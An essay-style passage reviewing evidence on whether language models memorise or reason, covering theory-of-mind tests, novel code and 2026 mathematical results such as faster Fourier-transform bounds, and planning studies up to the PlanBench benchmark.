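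Vafa and colleagues ran one version of their tests on ordinary language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined who sat where. The researchers then gave it two sets of clues that were worded differently but allowed the same arrangements, and asked whether each of five further statements was consistent with the clues. GPT-4 gave the same five answers for both sets in only 21% of cases. If its answers to the five statements were independent, it answered about 73% of individual statements the same way for both sets. That is better than the 50% expected from random yes-or-no answers, but poor for a model that had solved the puzzles.

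GPT-4 could write out its reasoning in these tests, so the inconsistency was not just caused by having to answer immediately. But GPT-4 predates reasoning models, and its score doesn't show how current models would do. The same test would be easy to repeat on them. With three people and three seats, there are only six arrangements to keep track of.

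## Theory-of-mind tests

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. Characters in a story often know different things, so a model that predicts what one of them will do may need to track what that character believes as well as what is true. Some researchers doubted that ordinary text was a good way to learn theory of mind.

### The false-belief task

The standard test is a short story in which someone misses an important event. In one version, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. The test-taker has to say where John will look for it.

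John leaves a cat in a basket, and it is moved to a box without his knowledge. He will look for it in the basket, because that is where he left it. Anyone who answers "the box" has confused their own knowledge with John's. A second question, about where the cat really is, checks that they followed the story. In another version, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate.

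Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, gave several reasons why models might learn theory of mind poorly from text. As with everyday physical facts, few writers explain the obvious, such as that a person who was out of the room didn't see what happened. Most text also follows one main character and says less about what everyone else thinks. Text also leaves out the alternatives that people chose not to say. If someone asks where Taylor lives and the answer is "Somewhere in the U.S.", the speaker probably doesn't know or doesn't want to say, but the text doesn't state this.

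GPT-3's results fitted this account. On stories like the one about John, it answered 90% to 100% of the factual questions correctly but at most 60% of the questions about beliefs, where guessing between the two locations would have scored 50%. On a separate test of everyday social situations, it did 5 to 15 points better on questions about the main character than on questions about other people. In one of these situations, Aubrey earned extra money by babysitting Tracey's children. GPT-3 answered that Tracey would want to save up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might want.

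Sap and colleagues wrote that increasing scale alone was "likely not the most effective way to create socially aware AI systems", and that a model trained purely on standard training text "might not learn" to reason about mental states. They did not say that language models could never learn theory of mind. They suggested adding text with more social detail, designing networks around people, or having models learn through interaction. Their claim about scale compares methods, so a later model's success can't refute it, and GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in more than size. The claim is too vague to test, but their reasons for it would look weaker if models learned to track beliefs from text alone.

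In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) expected language models to acquire theory of mind because language is full of stories about people who believe different things. No text has to state the rule that people act on their beliefs, even false ones. When a character searches in the wrong place or is surprised, a model can predict the text better if it has inferred what the character believed.

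### Kosinski's results

The classic stories and their answers are all over the web, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so a model could pass by recalling them. Kosinski therefore had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write 40 new ones, half about a moved object and half about a misleading label. The first version of his paper, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), reported high scores even for models from 2022.

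A model could still pass tests with new stories by assuming that the character is always wrong. Kosinski later revised the stories and added three versions of each in which the character's belief is true. In John's story, he watches Mark move the cat, hears about it by phone, or comes home to find that Mark has put the cat back in the basket. Kosinski also made a copy of each of the four versions with the two locations swapped. Each of the eight resulting versions had two questions, so a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve one task.

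| Model | Original tasks solved | Revised tasks solved, with controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, first version (2020) | about 40% | 0% |
| GPT-3, January 2022 | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2022 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 95% | 75% |

GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% when he added the true-belief versions, so much of its original success had not depended on what the character knew. GPT-4 did far better, solving 75% of the tasks. This matched the average for six-year-olds, although studies of children usually score less strictly. If a model's 16 answers per task were independent, it would need to get about 98% of them right to solve 75% of the tasks, and about 90% to solve 20%.

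### Comparisons with people

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave five kinds of test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, in 15 separate sessions for each model. They also collected answers from 1,907 people. To check for memorised answers, they wrote new items for every test they had taken from earlier publications. People and all three models were almost perfect on the false-belief stories, both old and new. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining why characters said things that weren't literally true.

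GPT-4 did worse on stories about social blunders. In one, Lisa tells Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, and the question is whether Lisa knew they were new. The correct answer is no, but GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't make this clear. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, so it had made the inference but avoided committing to it in its earlier answers.

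Llama 2, the weakest model overall, beat people on the original blunder test. The correct answer to the key question was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that tends to assume ignorance scores well. When Strachan and colleagues varied how likely the speaker was to know, Llama 2's advantage disappeared.

GPT-4 had been through reinforcement learning, so its results don't show what next-token prediction can teach by itself. The best comparison is *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 41 open models, many of them base models, on 192 short passages written for an earlier study. In half of the passages a character sees an object move, and in the other half the character doesn't. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the object's old and new locations as the next word.

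Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to what the character had seen. The best models scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people, and one of them was a base model with 13 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by about eight points for every tenfold increase in size, but Trott and colleagues didn't test the largest commercial models.

They also compared two ways of ending the story. People were more likely to give the wrong location when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the", perhaps because "thinks" hints that John is mistaken. The models showed the same bias, to about the same degree on average. But what the character had seen affected people's answers much more than any model's. Models may therefore be able to learn what "thinks" hints at from word patterns in text, while learning to work out a belief from events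 may be harder.

A claim that no pure next-token predictor could pass the standard task would now be false, if passing means doing clearly better than chance on new stories with both true and false beliefs. None of the base models did as well as people on that test.

### Altered stories

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (February 2023), Ullman took two of Kosinski's original stories and made small changes that should have reversed the answer. In one version the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to her believing that the bag held chocolate. In another prompt about the transparent bag, an extra space between two sentences changed GPT-3.5's preferred answer from popcorn to chocolate.

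Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets 100 simple products right but can't work out 213 × 261, it hasn't learned to multiply, despite a success rate of 99%. Kosinski replied that eight examples based on two stories are weak evidence of how often a model fails, and that GPT-3.5 might have misunderstood transparency instead of minds. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) found some support for the second point in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, where they changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time. They concluded that models often miss the step from seeing a transparent container to recognising its contents. But Kosinski's own controls support Ullman's conclusion about GPT-3.5, whose score fell by two thirds when some characters had true beliefs.

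de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's eight alterations, in case the originals had entered the training data. They gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which reasoned before answering. A model scored 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning and 0.5 for a partly correct one. The table gives the average over the four models and two questions per story.

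| Alteration | GPT-3.5: probability of the wrong answer | 2025 reasoning models: average score |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 0.94 |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 0.81 |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% | 0.94 |
| Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | 87% | 0.88 |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | 94% | 0.13 |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0.00 |
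| Mark phones John about moving the cat | 97% | 1.00 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | not tested |

Reasoning before answering raised Claude's score from 0.70 to 1.00 on the five alterations that the models mostly solved. No model solved the other two, although GPT-5 got partial credit for the one with transparent containers. In a story where someone moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, Claude called the problem a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and concluded that the owner would look on the chest. Ullman had predicted this kind of mistake from a model that had learned the usual plot too well.

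De Haan and colleagues suggest that people find these two alterations easy because they picture the scene, but people may not find them that easy. Strachan and colleagues gave alterations of this kind to 757 people, who failed half of them. The right answer for the transparent containers is also debatable, since John might head for the old one before he looks around. But this can't fully explain GPT-3.5's mistake, because it made the same one when Ullman added that John looked carefully around the room.

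Results reprinted by de Haan and colleagues show the same bias on a larger scale, in a reworded set of stories about moved objects. When OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned briefly, it answered 62.5% of the false-belief questions and 65.5% of the true-belief questions correctly. With much more reasoning, the figures were 99.5% and 28.5%. The average was 64% both times, so the extra reasoning had mostly made the model more likely to conclude that a character was mistaken.

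Ullman's report about GPT-3.5 was accurate, and he never claimed that later models would fail too. Later models have passed most of the alterations, but this has been shown only for models with further training. The models that de Haan and colleagues tested still failed two. Those models are well behind the best ones of December 2026, so even these failures may be out of date.

### Acting on beliefs

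A model might correctly say what someone believes and still fail to use this when it has to act. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) asked models to create a given belief in someone, rather than identify what that person believed. For example, to make Sally believe that a marble is in the basket when it is in a box, a model has to put the marble in the basket while she is watching, send her out of the room and then move it to the box. The models could influence beliefs only by moving people and objects, not by talking. Harder goals combined up to three beliefs, or included one person's belief about what another believed.

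GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than people. Its success depended more on the setting, such as a hospital or a wedding reception, than people's did. The human group was a fairly demanding comparison because Slater and colleagues had excluded anyone who failed two simple practice tasks.

They also turned each task into a story with questions, which makes it possible to compare reporting a belief with producing one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief tasks were about one-eighth as high when it had to act as when it answered questions. At that ratio, a model that passed 90% of the question versions would pass just over half of the action versions. GPT-5 did about equally well on both.

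Other tests still show a gap. *EnactToM* (2026) tests agents that have to coordinate in a simulated environment. Several models scored substantially higher on direct questions about beliefs than on tasks that required using those beliefs. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared people with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in three persuasion experiments. People did better in the one where success required working out the other party's mental state, and o3 did better in the two that depended on this less. A good persuader may therefore rely on arguments that usually work, without considering what a particular listener knows.

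The claim that language models can report beliefs but never act on them has been disproved only for models with further training, and GPT-5 is the clearest counterexample. These studies did not test base models, which are poorly suited to carrying out a series of actions.

### Belief representations inside models

Better scores may never settle the dispute about familiarity. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) replied to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, asking for tests that could rule out associative learning, as researchers on animal minds try to do. Ullman had gone further, arguing that even if a model passed every variation, one could reasonably doubt that it had theory of mind, because people judge minds partly by the process behind the behaviour. Researchers can examine that process in a model.

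In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) mainly tested base models. They used short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and asked either what Anna thinks or what is true. Each text contained two colours in random order, so a model couldn't succeed by copying the only colour or the latest one.

They found that a small part of the activations, which they call a slot, holds the colour the model is about to report. When they replaced the slot's contents with those from a text with a different colour, the model's answer changed to that colour. The same intervention changed answers about reality almost as strongly, so the slot doesn't record whether the colour is the one Anna believes or the real one. A separate part, which they call a router, determines which of those two colours the model reports.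 Changing the router could switch the answer from Anna's colour to the real one without bringing in a colour from another text.

Sometimes the text doesn't state Anna's belief, and the model must infer it from what she saw. For instance, she might see Ben paint the cup blue but miss someone repainting it red. Changing what she had seen changed the model's answer 99% of the time. The inferred colour was stored in largely the same slot as a stated one. Steele and colleagues build on work by Prakash and colleagues, who found that when a question is about a character's belief, the model retrieves information about what that character saw.

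This is good evidence that some base models track beliefs in the weak sense used for Othello, since their answers depend on an internal representation of what a character believes. The ability appeared between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, so small models' failures were again a poor predictor of how larger ones would do. The evidence covers only a few sentence patterns, mostly about the colours of objects, and Steele and colleagues did not ask the models to predict what anyone would do. They also did not test transparent containers, where the same method could show whether a model fails to represent that John can see the cat, or represents it but gives the usual answer anyway.

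## New code and new algorithms

Running a program shows whether it works, so coding ability is easier to check than the ability to track beliefs. Where a working program came from is harder to determine, because the web contains millions of programs and the model's training data may have included the same one or one much like it.

### What the sceptics claimed

Bender, Gebru and colleagues made the best-known version of the general argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed" in its training data. For code, this could mean that models copy programs, or that they can solve only problems like those in their training data.

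Models can copy existing code. In 2021 users got GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, to reproduce a famous routine from the video game Quake III, including the original comments. Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who helped sue GitHub in 2022, regarded Copilot as little more than another way to look up open-source code.

François Chollet, who designed a well-known set of puzzles for testing how AI handles unfamiliar tasks, made the other argument. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, he called language models a "big interpolative memory". In his view, they retrieve and blend stored solution patterns but cannot devise a new method for a problem unlike any they have seen. A model could have this limitation without copying any code, so evidence against copying does not refute his argument.

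### How researchers test for novelty

In 2021 OpenAI tested Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on code from GitHub. Its staff wrote 164 problems by hand, because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones, and ran each answer against a set of tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on its first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. Codex had learned only by next-token prediction, so its results disproved the claim that such a model can only repeat whole programs. The problems were short and mostly routine, though, so the results did not weaken Chollet's argument.

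When DeepMind built its contest-programming system AlphaCode (2022), it found that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed the tests in earlier collections were wrong, because the tests weren't thorough enough. Extra tests cut this to 4%. DeepMind also checked how much AlphaCode's solutions overlapped with its training data. The longest passages they shared with it were about as long as those in human contestants' solutions. GitHub found that roughly one Copilot suggestion in a thousand reproduced a long passage of its training code.

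Such searches can miss a copy with renamed variables or one translated into another programming language. Testing a model on problems written after its training data ended gives stronger evidence, because it can't have memorised their solutions. It may still have seen similar problems.

### Old and new contest problems

In March 2023 the engineer Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the dates had made no difference, the chance that its ten successes would all be on the older problems was 1 in 184,756. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor followed this up in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023) with easy problems from 2021. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September.

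This is strong evidence that GPT-4 was remembering solutions, at least in part. The finding was fair for GPT-4, but it no longer described the field by September 2025. At the world finals of the main university programming contest that month, teams had five hours to solve twelve newly written problems. OpenAI's models solved all twelve, eleven on the first submission, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten and the best human team solved eleven. Both companies' models solved a problem about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts that no human team solved.

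Chollet had changed his assessment by then. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, he said it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and argued that this required more than an ordinary language model.

Models also began to finish much longer pieces of work. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The copies had no internet access. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, costing about $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system, although one step in starting Linux on some machines still required an existing compiler.

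These results don't quite settle Chollet's question, because people who set contest problems expect contestants to use known techniques, and there were already many compilers for a model to learn from. A better test would be a problem that nobody had solved, preferably one whose answer contradicted what experts had written.

### What n log n means

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² single-digit multiplications, because every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. In 1960, a 23-year-old student found a faster method, although mathematicians had long believed there was none (Murtagh, 2026, *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*).

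The student was Anatoly Karatsuba. His method finds 12 × 34 with three multiplications instead of four: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting 3 and 8 from 21 leaves 10, the number of tens, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. Repeating this on the parts of longer numbers reduces the work of multiplying two n-digit numbers to about n^1.58 steps. The method is faster because it replaces multiplications with additions, which Quanta Magazine notes take much less computation.

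Faster multiplication methods use the Fourier transform. *What AI math is like* (2026), on vitalik.eth.limo, works through 1234 × 5678. Without carrying, the school method gives seven column totals: 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. Carrying then turns these into 7,006,652. Computing the column totals is the slow part, but some combinations of them can be found quickly. The digits of 1234 add up to 10 and those of 5678 to 26, and 10 × 26 = 260 is the sum of all seven totals. With alternating signs, starting from the last digit, the digits give 4 − 3 + 2 − 1 = 2 and 8 − 7 + 6 − 5 = 2. The product of these results, 4, is the alternating sum of the column totals, 32 − 52 + 61 − 60 + 34 − 16 + 5.

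A Fourier transform calculates eight such weighted sums for each number. Eight multiplications combine them in pairs, and a reverse transform recovers the column totals.

The method is fast only if the weighted sums can be computed quickly. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, saves work by reusing partial results. A simple related transform turns four inputs into a + b + c + d, a − b + c − d, a + b − c − d and a − b − c + d. Computing these separately takes twelve additions and subtractions. If you first find a + b, a − b, c + d and c − d, each output needs only one more step, for a total of eight.

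Every doubling of the number of inputs, n, adds one more round of this kind, and each round takes n steps. The total is n log n, where log n is the number of times you can halve n before reaching 1. For 1,024 inputs, that means 10,240 steps instead of more than a million.

### Why n log n looked like the limit

The table shows how the number of steps needed to multiply two n-digit numbers has fallen. It leaves out factors that do not depend on n.

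| Year | Method | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient | School method | n² |
| 1960 | Karatsuba | about n^1.58 |
| 1971 | Schönhage and Strassen | n log n log log n |
| 2021 | Harvey and van der Hoeven | n log n |
| 2026 | OpenAI's model | n (log n)^(1 − ε), for a tiny ε |

Schönhage and Strassen conjectured in 1971 that two n-digit integers could be multiplied in on the order of n log n steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven confirmed this fifty years later in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, by reducing multiplication to Fourier transforms. No one had yet proved that a faster method was impossible, as CNRS's *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers* pointed out.

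There were good reasons to expect such a proof. Since 1965, nobody had found a way to compute the Fourier transform in substantially fewer than n log n steps. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) compares the problem to sorting, where n log n is provably the best possible. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that methods that never multiply by a number larger than one need on the order of n log n steps to compute the Fourier transform. None of this ruled out a faster method, and in July 2026 Murtagh still described the fastest way to multiply as a mystery.

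### The October algorithms

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal frontier model. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

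The new algorithms included methods for the Fourier transform and for integer multiplication that take fewer than n log n steps, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse*. Cook gives the new bound for the Fourier transform as n (log n)^(1 − ε), where ε is 10⁻¹³. In the multiplication paper, ε is 2⁻¹⁸², or about 10⁻⁵⁵.

These improvements have no practical use. Even if the constant factors were the same, the new transform would take half as many steps as the old one only when (log n)^ε reached 2, which would require log n to be a number about three trillion digits long.

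David Harvey, who co-wrote the 2021 multiplication algorithm, nevertheless considers the improvement enormous. His *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) compares it with earlier advances. Martin Fürer's 2007 record improved on the 1971 method by a factor smaller than log log n. Any fixed power of log n, however small, eventually exceeds any multiple of log log n. Harvey found the result plausible, although after two weeks of hard work he understood only a small fraction of the paper presenting it.

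The model could not have found this answer in its training data, because the best published bound was n log n. Experts believed that bound was optimal, and Harvey wrote that most of the surprising results in OpenAI's release "were at least supposed to be true. This one was not." The model was therefore not just repeating the prevailing view.

### The exact answer for the Fourier transform

The October result showed that n log n was not the limit for the Fourier transform, but did not establish the actual limit. On 24 November OpenAI gave the limit for linear circuits, the standard theoretical model of such calculations. Each step in a linear circuit forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, as in the four-input example, but the weights can be any numbers. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that for n inputs, the smallest possible number of steps is about n√(log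 n), up to arbitrarily small extra powers of log n.

This required two proofs, one of which gives a method that needs about this many steps. The method starts from the plus-and-minus transform above, a sequence of log n simple operations. When a circuit handles many inputs together, with suitably shifted signs, a polynomial predicts almost every output exactly, and its degree grows only like the square root of the number of operations. The few places where the prediction fails are known in advance, and the method repairs them separately.

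The other proof shows that no linear circuit can do much better, whatever weights it uses. It rewrites any small circuit as a matrix with a simple structure plus a few extra entries, then shows that the Fourier transform can't take that form unless the circuit has about n√(log n) steps. Since the 1970s, theorists had been trying to prove that some explicit calculation of this kind needs more than a constant multiple of n steps, with no restrictions on the circuit.

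OpenAI published both proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean checks a proof much as hidden tests check a program, except that it covers every case. It doesn't establish whether the theorem it checked is the one people care about, so Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests when AI has written the Lean code. Here the formal statement is short enough to read, and Maier found that it matches the paper. A blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the proof in about four hours and confirmed that the checker rejected a version deliberately given the wrong exponent.

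The possible savings are larger than in October but still modest. With a million inputs, n log n is about 20 million steps and n√(log n) is about 4.5 million, so Maier estimates a speed-up of at most four or five times, ignoring constant factors. Real programs also spend much of their time moving data, which is not included in the theory.

### New ideas or recombined ones

A sceptic can reply that the model was still recombining what it had read, and this is partly true. Harvey says the multiplication method builds directly on the 2021 algorithm. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick in the solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He still called the solutions "deeply creative", and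 recalled a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

Other proofs looked less familiar. OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In messages that Aaronson published, she complained that the paper was almost unreadable without AI help. She said it "invents a completely new bizarre code" using a recursive construction unlike the standard ones.

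The claim that models only recombine is therefore too vague to test unless its supporters say what would not count as recombination. If it is recombination to combine the 2021 algorithm with new ideas and beat a limit that its own inventors believed in, then most human mathematics is recombination too, and recombination does not prevent discovery. Chollet's claim is more precise, and these results refute it, but only for models with further training, because no base model has done anything comparable.

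### Counterexamples and proofs

A narrower suggestion was that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample can disprove a general statement, while a proof has to cover every case. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, from August, Gowers (2026) observed that almost all of the most famous problems models had solved until then were solved by counterexamples. These included the Jacobian conjecture and the question of whether non-sofic groups exist, which had been a major open problem in group theory. He also pointed out that models could prove difficult statements, and he expected the pattern to change quickly.

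Leech and colleagues reported that, two months later, counterexamples had settled only 78 (21%) of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release. Most open problems might call for proofs anyway, so that share needs a comparison. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results by people over the past decade, so AI did not favour counterexamples more than people did.

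According to the same analysis, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for one year was four. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some easily described ones, lie on a single line. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude models to prove a more general version in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) announced the news in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, whose ironic title many readers took literally.

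These counts depend on what qualifies as a counterexample, which Gowers shows is hard to define. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The opposite statement is that for every number N, some larger odd number is not such a sum. Vinogradov disproved that statement by finding an N for which it fails, so the theorem is technically a counterexample, but nobody would call it one. The algorithms are also hard to classify. The October multiplication method is a single object that refutes the general belief that no method beats n log n. The November result contains both such an object and a proof about every possible linear circuit, so counting it as only one would be misleading.

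The published successes also don't show which problems the model failed to solve. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 in the release, so the claimed solutions cover about 6% of the problems posed. Researchers would need to know what the rest were to find out whether some kinds of problem are still harder for the model than others.

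## Planning

Several critics said that language models couldn't plan, which long proofs and large programs seem to require. They made two different claims. One was that a model that writes one token at a time can't look ahead, so it starts each sentence without having worked out how it will end. The other was that such a model can't solve planning problems, which require finding a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. These claims need separate evidence, because a model might look ahead to the end of a line of verse and still be unable to plan a delivery route.

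### Looking ahead in verse

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and rhyme with the first. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written sensible words and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or picked the rhyme first and written a line that led up to it.

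The researchers traced the word "rabbit" back through the network's features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". In a similar experiment, changing these features at any other token had no effect on the rhyme.

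In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers also activated the feature for a word the model had not chosen, either "rabbit" or "green", at the line break. The model ended its next line with that word 70% of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which the model normally followed with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature activated, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but builds up to the new word.

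This is strong evidence that the model had chosen the end of the line before starting it. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also received further training after pretraining, so the result doesn't show what a base model would do. But next-token prediction rewards this kind of plan. A poet who has "rabbit" in mind picks opening words that lead to it, so a model that guesses the rhyme can better predict the opening.

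*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) turns this kind of experiment into a general test. A model counts as planning only if changing a feature early in the text changes both a later word and the words in between. By this test, Gemma 2 2B improvised when it completed the same rhyming task, so a correct rhyme alone doesn't show that a model planned it.

### How much models prepare for later tokens

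Ordinary prose requires less foresight than verse. Wu and colleagues measured how much models prepare for later tokens by comparing ordinary training with myopic training, which does not reward such preparation. A model the size of GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A similar model given only the latest token reached 5.33. Access to the earlier text therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training, and myopic training preserved 94% of that reduction. The myopic model predicted slightly better at the start of a text, because it could use all its computation for the next token, but it fell behind as the text went on.

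Preparation mattered much more when Wu and colleagues trained models of this size to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. On products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic one 26%. The ordinary model also learned to multiply two four-digit numbers without written steps, which Bai and colleagues' networks had failed to do. It may have succeeded because its 10 million training examples included many easier products.

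*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found a similar contrast between tasks. Models that learned strings from an artificial grammar prepared mostly for the next few tokens, since nearby symbols largely determine what can follow. Models that learned to find paths prepared for tokens much further ahead, even when they were trained only to predict the next token. Left-to-right prediction may still not be the best way to teach planning. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) found hints that models plan better on a simple graph task if they learn to predict tokens in any order.

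The claim that a next-token predictor can't look ahead is therefore false. How far a model looks ahead seems to depend on its size and on how much looking ahead helps with the task.

### The prediction in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, then at Microsoft, studied an early version of GPT-4 in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023). They argued that writing one word at a time limits a model's ability to "plan ahead" on complex tasks, in the words of *UPAR* (2023). One of their examples was calculating 2 × 8 + 7 × 6 without writing out the steps. Another was writing a short poem whose last line repeats the words of the first in reverse order. The first line has to make sense in both directions, so the writer needs to consider the last line before starting.

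Current models can do much harder arithmetic than this without writing out the steps, though they still fail at calculations with many nested steps. The poem should also be easier for a reasoning model, which can draft the last line in its chain of thought before it writes the first.

*UPAR* recommends prompting a model to write a brief plan before it solves a problem, on the grounds that models that write word by word "inherently lack" slow, deliberate thinking. But if a written plan can supply that thinking, the model lacks it only when it answers immediately. Bubeck, who has since moved to OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the company's model "is reasoning like a human would".

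### A planning problem

Blocksworld is a standard test for planning programs. A robot hand can hold one block at a time and pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is on the table beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

The obvious approach is to achieve one part of the goal and then the other, but this fails in either order. If the hand moves C to the table and puts A on B, it can't then put B on C without taking A off again. If it starts by putting B on C, A is stuck at the bottom of the pile. The shortest plan has six steps:

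1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Put B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Put A on B.

A classical planner is a program that finds such plans by searching through possible actions and their results. A much simpler program can check a plan by carrying out its steps one at a time, so nobody has to judge whether it looks reasonable.

### Kambhampati's claim

The most prominent critic of language models' planning is Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that "auto-regressive LLMs cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". Their reason, close to LeCun's, was that a system that takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own".

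In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati argued that models produce plans without search, through "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that a model reconstructs a likely answer from its training text. This would explain why models give sensible general advice about, say, organising a wedding, since that text describes what such plans usually contain. But he argued that they can't assemble the steps so that none spoils another, a problem that arises with the two parts of the Blocksworld goal. He recommended using models to suggest plans for a separate program to check.

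He also proposed renaming the objects and actions to distinguish planning from retrieval. New names don't affect a classical planner because the problem is still the same. A model that retrieves plans should do much worse, since the words no longer match anything in its training data.

But improvement from further training would not have persuaded him. He wrote that fine-tuning a model on planning problems only turns planning into retrieval and "doesn't prove that LLMs are able to plan". The renaming test is therefore especially important, because it lets others check a consequence of his claim.

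### PlanBench scores

Kambhampati's group has tracked models' progress with *PlanBench* (2022), whose main test set has 600 Blocksworld problems. Each problem has three to five blocks and a shortest plan of 2 to 16 steps. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 solved none of the five-block problems and produced no correct plan longer than eight steps.

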